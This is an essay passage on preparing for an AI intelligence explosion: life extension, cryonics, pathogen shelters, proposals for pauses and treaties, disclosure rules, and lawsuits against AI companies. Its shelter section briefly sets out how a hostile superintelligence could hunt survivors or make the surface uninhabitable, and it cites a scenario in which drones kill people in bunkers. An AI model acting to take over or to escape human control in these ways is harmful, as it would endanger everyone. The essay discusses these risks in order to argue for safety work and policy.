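Kurzweil's four months a year is close to the historical average for whole populations. According to *Ethics of a long life*, life expectancy at birth in the best-performing countries has grown by about three months a year since 1850. But much of that gain came from saving babies and children, which doesn't add to an adult's remaining years.

Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied 23 rich countries. Among people born between 1900 and 1938 in the leading countries, average lifespan rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. For people born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods gave a rise of 0.22 to 0.29 years, and none of these groups is forecast to live to 100 on average. More than half of the slowdown comes from smaller improvements in mortality among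 children under five, whose deaths are now so rare that preventing more of them would add little to average lifespan.

For a middle-aged reader, the most relevant figure is the gain in life expectancy from people living longer after 60. The forecast for Switzerland is about 0.09 years, or five weeks, for each successive birth year. That gain would have to rise about elevenfold to reach escape velocity.

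These forecasts extend past trends, so they can't rule out a break from them. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* notes that many people in the 1960s thought medicine had nearly exhausted its gains, just before progress against heart disease proved them wrong. Under Amodei's forecast, medical progress would be about ten times as fast. An older person would then gain about 0.9 years of life per calendar year instead of 0.09, just short of escape velocity. If that pace lasted ten years, the gain would be about nine years instead of one.

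Laboratory results give some hope for life extension. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* mentions that silencing a single gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan, and that researchers have extended the remaining lives of old animals by "reprogramming" cells to a younger state. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, however, argues that the body is so interconnected that slowing its ageing without serious side effects would be extremely hard.

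People are also much harder to study than worms. TechSpot's *Some AI researchers are taking up smoking* (2026) notes that an AI-generated drug reported in September 2026 seemed to slow ageing in patients, but only according to biological markers, which don't prove that anyone will live longer. Kurzweil expects that by the end of this decade, simulations will produce some key trial results in hours. But researchers would first have to check those simulations against real people, and it takes decades to learn whether a treatment given at 50 helps someone reach 100.

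De Grey's own forecast is a reason to be cautious about predictions of life extension. In 2004 he thought it highly likely that, with about $100 million a year, researchers could treble the remaining life of middle-aged mice within ten years. They didn't, but his programme never got that much money. He was more careful about people, and thought effective treatments for them were at least 25 years away and possibly 100.

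### Exercise, vaccines and pills

Ordinary health advice is useful even if all of these dates are wrong. *How I'm preparing for AGI and ASI* begins its list with "Stay alive", which it explains as going to the gym, eating well and avoiding alcohol and cigarettes.

The evidence on smoking is among the strongest for any lifestyle factor. Richard Doll and his colleagues followed British doctors for fifty years from 1951 and found that men who kept smoking died about ten years earlier than men who never smoked. Stopping at 30 recovered almost all of those years, and stopping at 50 recovered about six.

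People who walk briskly for two and a half hours a week live roughly three years longer than people who do no exercise, though part of that difference exists because healthy people find it easier to be active. The evidence for many vaccines is stronger because researchers tested them in randomized trials.

Kurzweil takes numerous pills, according to *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine*, and he and Grossman founded a company that sold supplements. Supplements work well for people with a deficiency, but no trial has shown that taking many of them makes healthy people live longer. Some do harm. In a Finnish trial of 29,000 male smokers, doctors had hoped beta-carotene would prevent lung cancer, but the men who took it had 18% more cases than those who didn't.

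Some longevity companies skip much of the usual testing. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) quotes the head of one start-up as saying, "We don’t work in mice. We work in billionaires." The company makes a "water-based drink" meant to reverse the ageing of cells.

### Is smoking safe if AI will cure cancer?

Faith in future medicine can also lead people to take worse care of themselves. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, said on CBS in October 2026 that AI researchers had taken up smoking. Gruber (2026), in *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking*, points out that Sankar named nobody, and IBTimes UK's *Some AI Researchers Are Taking Up Smoking as a 'Flex'* (2026) reports that he offered no evidence.

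Sankar told the story as an example of "mass psychosis", so I wouldn't assume the habit is common. But some people do reason this way. PCWPlus' *Azért dohányoznak a techbrók, mert az AI úgyis megtalálja a rák gyógymódját* quotes a social media user who became much more relaxed about smoking after deciding that medicine would solve all our health problems in the 2030s.

The bet is least foolish for a 25-year-old, because most of the deaths that smoking causes come decades later. Even then, it only pays off if several things go right:

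1. AI leads to cures for all the cancers that smoking causes, and not just some of them.
2. It also leads to cures for heart disease, strokes and lung disease. In the United States, cancer accounts for only about a third of deaths from smoking.
3. The treatments get through trials and reach the smoker in time.
4. They repair damage that has already happened, such as destroyed lung tissue.

Someone who expects the world to end in 2030 could accept all these objections and still smoke, but the belief in Sankar's story is different.

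Believing in escape velocity is a reason to be more careful. Suppose smoking raises your chance of dying before it arrives by two percentage points, and people who reach it live another 500 years on average. Smoking then shortens your expected life by 10 years, about as much as it did for the doctors Doll studied. Those numbers are invented, but the loss from dying too early grows with the number of years you expect future medicine to add.

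### Cryonics

Cryonics is meant for people who die before the cures arrive. After a doctor declares a member dead, a team cools the body and replaces the blood with chemicals that prevent ice from forming. The tissue becomes glass-like, and the company stores it in liquid nitrogen at −196°C, where decay practically stops. Some members choose to have only their head preserved. The aim is to preserve the brain's structure, especially the connections between neurons that probably hold memories and personality.

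Some steps of this process have worked in animals. In 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota stored rat kidneys in this way for up to 100 days, then rewarmed and transplanted them, and the rats survived. But nobody has revived a person, or any other whole mammal, from such a temperature. Reviving a person would require repairing the damage from the original illness, the minutes without oxygen, the protective chemicals and the cracks that form during cooling. People who had only their heads preserved would also need new bodies.

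A cryonics company also has to stay in business until revival becomes possible, if it ever does. In the 1970s, bodies stored in a vault at Chatsworth, California, thawed after the money to keep them cold ran out.

The Cryonics Institute in Michigan has charged $28,000 to preserve a whole body, not including a team to stand by and transport it. Alcor in Arizona has charged $220,000, or $80,000 for just the head. Many members pay with life insurance, which is cheap for young people.

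Hardly anyone defends cryonics as likely to work. The argument is that a small chance of a second life may be worth the price. Suppose you give these odds:

- 50% that a team reaches you quickly
- 30% that your brain keeps what matters
- 50% that the company survives
- 30% that somebody learns how to revive you and does it

Multiplying these odds gives about a 2% chance of revival, so at $80,000, each expected revival costs roughly $3.6 million. US government agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the bet isn't absurd for someone who can easily afford it. But the odds are guesses, and if the second were 1% instead of 30%, each expected revival would cost over $100 million.

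An intelligence explosion would improve some of these odds, since it might bring revival sooner and so reduce the time a company has to survive. Cryonics would still do little for a healthy 30-year-old, who would probably live to see the cures anyway, or for anyone if AI killed the staff who maintain the liquid nitrogen storage. It makes the most sense for someone who is old or seriously ill and expects powerful AI to arrive soon and turn out well.

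### Brain implants and uploading

Kurzweil's other route is to merge with the machines. He thinks the main obstacle is the limited amount of information that can pass between brain and computer, but that connecting to the top layer of the neocortex would be enough, according to *A futurist predicts that humanity will be able to stop aging* (2025).

Existing brain implants are medical devices for people who can't move or speak. In 2023 a Stanford team used one to turn a paralysed woman's attempts at speech into text at 62 words a minute. In 2024 Elon Musk's company Neuralink gave its first implant to Noland Arbaugh, who used it to play computer chess with his thoughts. Many of the implant's electrode threads soon slipped out of place, but engineers recovered much of the lost performance by changing the software.

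People normally talk at about 150 words a minute, so a healthy person can communicate with AI faster by speaking to it than through a surgically implanted brain interface. That may change, but for now you can get nearly all the benefit of AI through a screen.

Uploading would go further by running a copy of the mind on a computer. Kurzweil expects the digital part of our thinking to grow until it can model the biological part and back it up. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. To map it, they had to cut the brain into thousands of thin slices. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring map alone also doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience.

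Even a perfect copy might not be you. If a company scanned your brain and you woke up the next day, the copy would seem to be a second person, and it's hard to see why your death would make it you. Kurzweil calls this a philosophical question and leaves it open. He also admits that criminals might trick or force people into deleting their backups, but hopes for safeguards like those on nuclear weapons. Ellsberg's account of how those weapons were controlled makes the comparison less reassuring.

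Mind uploading is not yet available, so people who want it can do little except stay healthy or sign up to have their brains preserved.

### Shelters against engineered disease

The advice so far is about living long enough to benefit from AI, but some people are also preparing to survive what others might do with it. "Henry", an AI safety researcher who asked the journalist Rob Price not to use his real name, planned a shelter made from an airtight tent, a stack of high-grade air filters and three years' supply of food. He expected to pay less than $10,000, according to 不懂经's (2026) Chinese translation of Price's article, *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*. He later decided to buy land in California and build something more permanent.

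The entrepreneur Ulrik Horn sells a ready-made version for $39,000 and planned to ship the first ones in 2026, according to Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?*. He worries most about mirror bacteria, which scientists might one day build from mirror images of the molecules in normal life. Immune systems might fail to recognize them, and few natural predators could eat them, so they could spread through soil and air.

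A fan blows filtered air into Horn's plastic "bubble", which keeps the pressure inside higher than outside, so air leaks out and not in. Horn, in *Last Line of Defense*, works out how good the filters have to be:

1. In the worst dust storms, a cubic metre of air holds about 10 million microbes.
2. Four people need about 58,000 cubic metres of air a year.
3. At dust-storm levels all year, nearly 600 billion microbes would reach the filters.
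4. To keep the chance of even one getting through below 1%, the filters can let through only about one in 100 trillion.

A single standard filter lets through one particle in 2,000, so Horn puts several in a row. In a test at Los Alamos, filters in series let through one particle in a trillion on average and one in ten billion at worst. On Horn's assumptions, including a deliberately harsh one about dust storms, the average rate would give about a 44% chance of at least one microbe getting in during the year, and the worst rate would let in nearly 60 microbes. Horn is fairly certain that more filters would solve this.

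The filters may be easier to get right than the rest of the shelter. The shelter has to stand inside a larger building, because strong gusts could push outside air in. It also has to get rid of up to 50 litres of waste a day without letting anything back in. People are most at risk when they enter or leave, and the best protective suits Horn found are far less effective than the filters. Householders who want to seal a room face similar problems on a smaller scale. In *Sealing my House Against Pathogens*, chillphysicsenjoyer describes trying to block the gaps in a draughty British flat with insulation foam.

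The price of Horn's first model covers only the bubble, filters, water and waste systems. He estimates that solar power, a year's food for four, a protective suit and equipment for disinfecting people as they enter would add about $24,000, bringing the total to around $63,000.

Such a shelter makes more sense against an engineered virus that vaccines could stop within a year or two. But you would have to get in before catching it, which might be impossible if it spread for weeks without symptoms. With mirror bacteria, it may never be safe to come out unless people elsewhere find a solution. Horn, who sells shelters, sees them as a desperate last resort and thinks most effort should go into prevention.

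### Ordinary supplies

Cheap supplies cover the more likely emergencies. If a cyberattack shut down power, water and card payments for two weeks, a household would need drinking water, food that doesn't require cooking, essential medicines, a torch, a battery radio and some cash. The usual American advice of a gallon of water per person per day comes to about 210 litres for a family of four over the two weeks. Well-fitting masks would help in a pandemic, and enough food to stay at home for a few weeks would help even more.

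Most of these measures take a few hundred dollars and a weekend. An underground bunker costs far more. Ron Hubbard, who makes them in Texas, told Fortune (2024) that his protect against anything from a tornado to a pandemic, but a buyer would need to check the air filters before relying on one in a pandemic.

| Disaster | Ordinary supplies | Filtered shelter | Underground bunker |
|---|---|---|---|
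| Two weeks without power, water or card payments | Very useful | Adds almost nothing | Adds almost nothing |
| Engineered virus | Let you stay at home for a while | Useful if you enter uninfected | Useful only with good filters |
| Mirror bacteria | Not enough | Might buy a year or more | Useful only with filters as good as Horn's |
| Nuclear fallout | Let you stay indoors while radiation falls | Keeps out dust but not radiation | Very useful outside the blast area |
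| Hostile superintelligence | Useless | Useless | Useless |

A shelter protects people until a danger passes or others deal with it. Fallout decays, power companies repair their lines and scientists develop vaccines. A hostile superintelligence would not go away, and nobody outside would be coming to help. It could look for survivors through purchase records, satellite images or the heat from a ventilation pipe, then cut off their air. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, drones kill people sheltering in bunkers. An AI whose goal was only to take the planet's resources wouldn't need to look for survivors, because it could make the surface uninhabitable and wait for their food to run out.

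Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, once proposed a bunker to protect the company's researchers from governments that might try to seize the technology (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025). A bunker could at least slow down such an attempt.

Supplies and shelters could still help if an AI attacked and failed. It might release a virus or disable the power grid before people shut it down, and anyone who survived the first weeks would live in a world that others could repair.

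## What can people do together?

Most private precautions depend on other people. Someone who waits out an engineered epidemic in a filtered shelter still needs others to develop the vaccine. Savings are useful only while a government enforces your right to them, and no household can buy protection from a hostile superintelligence.

Chan and colleagues describe three dangers of an intelligence explosion, and a family can do little about any of them by itself. The first is that new threats could arrive faster than society can adapt. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. The second is that people could lose control of AI, and the third is that the checks that countries, companies and branches of government place on one another could fail.

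Economists call protection against such dangers a public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they helped, so everyone is tempted to leave the work to others. Suppose your efforts would cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million. If you value your own life at $10 million, the reduction is worth $10 to you, which wouldn't pay for an afternoon's work. But with eight billion people alive, the same effort would save 8,000 lives on average.

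### Can one person make a difference?

If 10,000 people worked for ten years and together cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each would have cut it by one in a million on average. A newcomer would probably contribute less, because others have already taken the most useful jobs, but even a tenth of the average would save 800 lives in expectation.

Few people work on AI safety, so important jobs are more likely to remain undone. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked on it full-time, roughly 600 of them in technical research. The field has probably grown since, but the leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers to make AI more capable.

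The group's chance of success isn't tiny, though each person's share is small in the same way that one vote is. So the case for acting together doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number, a kind of argument some people distrust because it could justify almost anything.

A more serious worry is that the work could do harm. People who feared dangerous AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now racing to build it. If the newcomer has a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, the expected benefit falls from 800 lives to 80. Choosing the right project may therefore matter more than working hard at it.

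### A pause

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research and models from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, according to Constantin. In his interview with Patel, he argued that a company may need to slow down in the middle of an intelligence explosion because something is wrong with its models. If China has stolen those models by then, slowing down would give China the lead, so better security would make it possible for the company to stop.

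Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* shows what such an agreement might look like. In this scenario, companies make all AI research public, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and countries accept "mutually assured compute destruction". As with nuclear deterrence, neither side expects to gain by cheating, because each could destroy the other's AI chips. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), introducing *AI 2040*, say that superintelligence would have arrived in their scenario in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, so the deal delays it by ten years.

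Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further with a draft treaty, published in November 2025, that would ban large training runs, restrict research into better algorithms, and require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 top-end AI chips.

At a conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink, objected that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel*.

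Hodak's objection is weak for a short pause and much stronger for a long one. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses as much electricity as a city, and only a few companies can make the chips, so inspectors could find the largest projects without watching ordinary people. But if better methods keep cutting the compute needed by two-thirds each year, the same training run would need about 1,200 chips after four years and 15 after eight, which would fit in a cupboard and be much harder to find. A treaty could prevent this by restricting research on algorithms, but governments would then have to police what scientists study and publish.

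Competition with China raises a similar problem, because the US could lose its lead if it paused alone for more than a few months. Lifland and colleagues reply that the lead is already insecure, since China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. The risk of theft supports Christiano's demand for better security, but a pause of several years would still need China's agreement. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about how soon superintelligence will come, told Patel that the US should stop antagonizing China if it will need a treaty.

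Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. One concern raised was that people still wouldn't understand what was at stake. A pause that ended before the dangerous period might also use up public support for a second one. Christiano thinks the dangerous period could begin within months and that stopping halfway through would have serious downsides. Erdil doubts that a software explosion is that close, so he sees less risk in waiting for clearer evidence.

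Mowshowitz says he hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. A pause would give people more time to work on that problem, though it would not solve it.

### Preparing governments in advance

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If the last century had happened ten times faster, they write, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The president's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

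People and parliaments wouldn't speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a world where technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They therefore want governments to start now. Democracies could spread data centres and chip production among themselves, so that no single country or company controls them all. Officials could remove rules that needlessly stop them from using advanced AI, and lawyers could work out who should own resources in space and whether digital minds should have rights. Chan and colleagues suggest emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control, and war games to practise them.

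MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving all this for superintelligent advisers to do later, because some of the dangers will come before we have advisers we can trust, and some agreements are only possible before superintelligence is built. Two countries that each think they have an even chance of building it first might agree today to share the benefits, because each is afraid of losing. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to sign. The winner might also break an earlier agreement, so the countries would need a way to enforce it.

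Preparing for one danger can make another worse. Spreading advanced AI among many countries makes it harder for one ruler to seize power, but then more governments have to agree to any pause. *AI 2040* accepts this trade-off by letting many companies reach the frontier under a common agreement.

### Making companies disclose more

Outsiders know about the feedback loop mostly from figures that companies chose to publish. For example, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify which figures the companies must report.

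They suggest that companies tell governments and outside auditors how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. These figures would help researchers determine whether extra experiment compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, as Tadepalli suspects, and estimate the returns parameter more accurately. A stricter version would place independent inspectors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

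Companies object that disclosure would help their rivals, which is why Anthropic removed so much from METR's report. They could report the sensitive figures to officials in confidence, but the public would then have to trust those officials. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with badly designed powers over AI research could slow every company except its favourite.

Rivals would learn little about how to build a better model from a few rough figures, such as the yearly growth in experiment compute. The figures might still encourage a race by showing that one company had sped up. Even so, the case for disclosure is stronger than the case for the other proposals. Disclosure takes little effort, and it doesn't depend on who is right about takeoff, since the figures could just as easily show that the loop is fading.

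### Sharing the gains

If AI destroys most wages, a country could tax the profits and pay everyone an income, or it could give everyone a share in the companies. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year. A tenth of that, divided equally among 340 million people, would be about $9,000 each. If the economy grew tenfold, a tenth would be about $90,000 each.

Alaska has run a small version of the ownership scheme since 1982. A state fund invests some of its oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, typically between $1,000 and $2,000. For countries with no AI companies to tax, researchers at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits.

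People often object that a guaranteed income would discourage work. In a recent American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. This loss of work is a real drawback today, but it would hardly matter if AI could do their jobs for almost nothing. Until then, a payment that starts small and grows with AI profits would avoid most of the loss.

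It is harder to make sure the payments continue once people can no longer threaten to strike. Ownership gives them a legal claim, but politicians can change the law. Since 2016 Alaska has usually paid smaller dividends than its original formula would have given, even though its residents still have jobs and votes. Workers would therefore do better to demand a scheme while employers still need them.

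None of this would protect people from a hostile AI like the one in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

### The case for speed

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million preventable deaths, more than in any single year of the Second World War. This is a strong argument against a pause, and people can make it without being greedy or ignoring the risks.

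If we count only people alive today, losing 30 million of them to a one-year pause is as bad as adding about 0.4 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The pause is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than that. A ten-year pause would have to cut it by about 4 points, so someone who puts the risk at 1% would reject it even if it removed the risk completely. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could support either pause.

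The answer also depends on age. If superintelligence would cure everything, the risk to you from a year's delay is roughly your chance of dying that year. That chance is well under 1% for a 30-year-old and around 5% for an 80-year-old, so older people have much more to lose from a pause. Concern for future generations is a reason for caution, because delay would only postpone their better lives, while extinction would prevent them from living at all.

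The figure of 30 million is probably too high, because researchers could keep using existing AI to look for cures during a pause, and new treatments would take years to reach most patients.

Others want to develop AI quickly to beat rivals. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that President Trump supports rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. If superintelligence brings military dominance, it matters a great deal whether a democracy or a dictatorship gets it first. But this assumes that the winner can control it, and racing leaves less time to learn how. Chan and colleagues also warn that a rival who expects to lose might attack first.

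### What has happened so far

On 12 September 2026, the heads of the four largest AI companies themselves endorsed a slowdown, all within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026).

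Any of these companies could have slowed down alone, but their proposals relied on rivals and governments joining in (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). OpenAI did act alone later that month. It said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume without more safeguards (Downing, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). METR's study of Anthropic ended in October, so it would barely reflect a slowdown that began in September.

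Others have gone to court. The table draws on Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

| Who sued | What they want a court to forbid | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, in June | OpenAI developing new models without outside oversight (requested in September) | The judge had not decided |
| Eight states, in October | OpenAI developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they share human values | Newly filed |
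| Four nonprofits, on 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division developing more advanced models | Newly filed |

Florida's attorney general argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The eight states' demand could amount to a ban, though it may sound milder. Christiano thinks no single current method has better than even odds of letting us control a superintelligence, so OpenAI would struggle to ensure such control.

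The nonprofits, which include the consumer group Public Citizen, are suing under a California law against unfair competition. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They also say the companies are creating a public nuisance, and they use the executives' own warnings as evidence. Amodei, for instance, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

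Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with threats from AI, a kind of loss that California's Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 case. Even if the court lets them sue, they are asking a state judge to stop much of an industry, largely because of harm that hasn't happened yet. They will probably find it easier to obtain internal documents or a narrower order.

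Congress hasn't passed a general law on AI safety. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed one that would make companies submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme before release. Swenson reports that the Democrats who won control of Congress in November 2026 stress the need for regulation. Trump, she reports, has mostly let companies regulate themselves but is open to more safeguards. He could still veto a stricter law, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

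The public seems to want more caution. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans favoured rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. In another poll that year, of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64% opposed building superhuman AI at least until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position, so Gallup's result is the better evidence. Neither poll shows how many people would change their vote over AI.

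### What you can do

People who can change career might work on security, auditing, AI safety research or government policy. They don't all need to be programmers. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) points out that nobody has publicly worked through the rival plans for superintelligence in as much detail as *AI 2040*, and asks others to write such scenarios. A good historian or economist could write one. *AI 2027* reached the US vice president, so detailed scenarios can get powerful people's attention, without necessarily changing policy.

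Staff at AI companies have more direct influence. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, but abandoned that commitment in 2025. The chief executives' calls for a slowdown came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning. The resignation may have influenced them, but the summer's hacking incidents may have too.

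Donations can pay someone else to do the work. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, ten years of work cost $1.5 million. If that work is expected to save 800 lives, the cost is about $1,900 per life, compared with roughly $5,000 for the best charities that prevent malaria. If the risk of doing harm reduces the expected benefit to 80 lives, the cost rises to about $19,000 per life. A donor who doubts these guesses has a good reason to choose a malaria charity, whose results are much easier to measure.

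The best evidence for political action comes from experiments on lobbying. In Michigan, researchers randomly chose which state legislators constituents would call about a bill against school bullying. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Calls about AI would probably have a smaller effect, because AI companies lobby much harder than anyone did over that bill, but a call takes only a few minutes. It is more useful to ask for something specific, such as a rule requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, than to say that AI is frightening. People who would rather join a campaign can start with groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which lists actions for the public.

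Campaigns have also helped to bring about international agreements. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Consumers gave up the sprays, scientists kept pressing the case, and in 1987 governments agreed to a treaty to phase out the gases. Every member of the United Nations has since joined it. However, manufacturers could switch to substitutes at a modest cost, while the companies trying to build superintelligence have no substitute that would satisfy them.

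Teslo complains that most of society, including some very intelligent people, has dismissed these questions without joining the debate. People can join it without believing in an intelligence explosion. For example, sceptics and people who fear extinction can both ask Anthropic to publish the same evidence on how fast its experiment compute grew.
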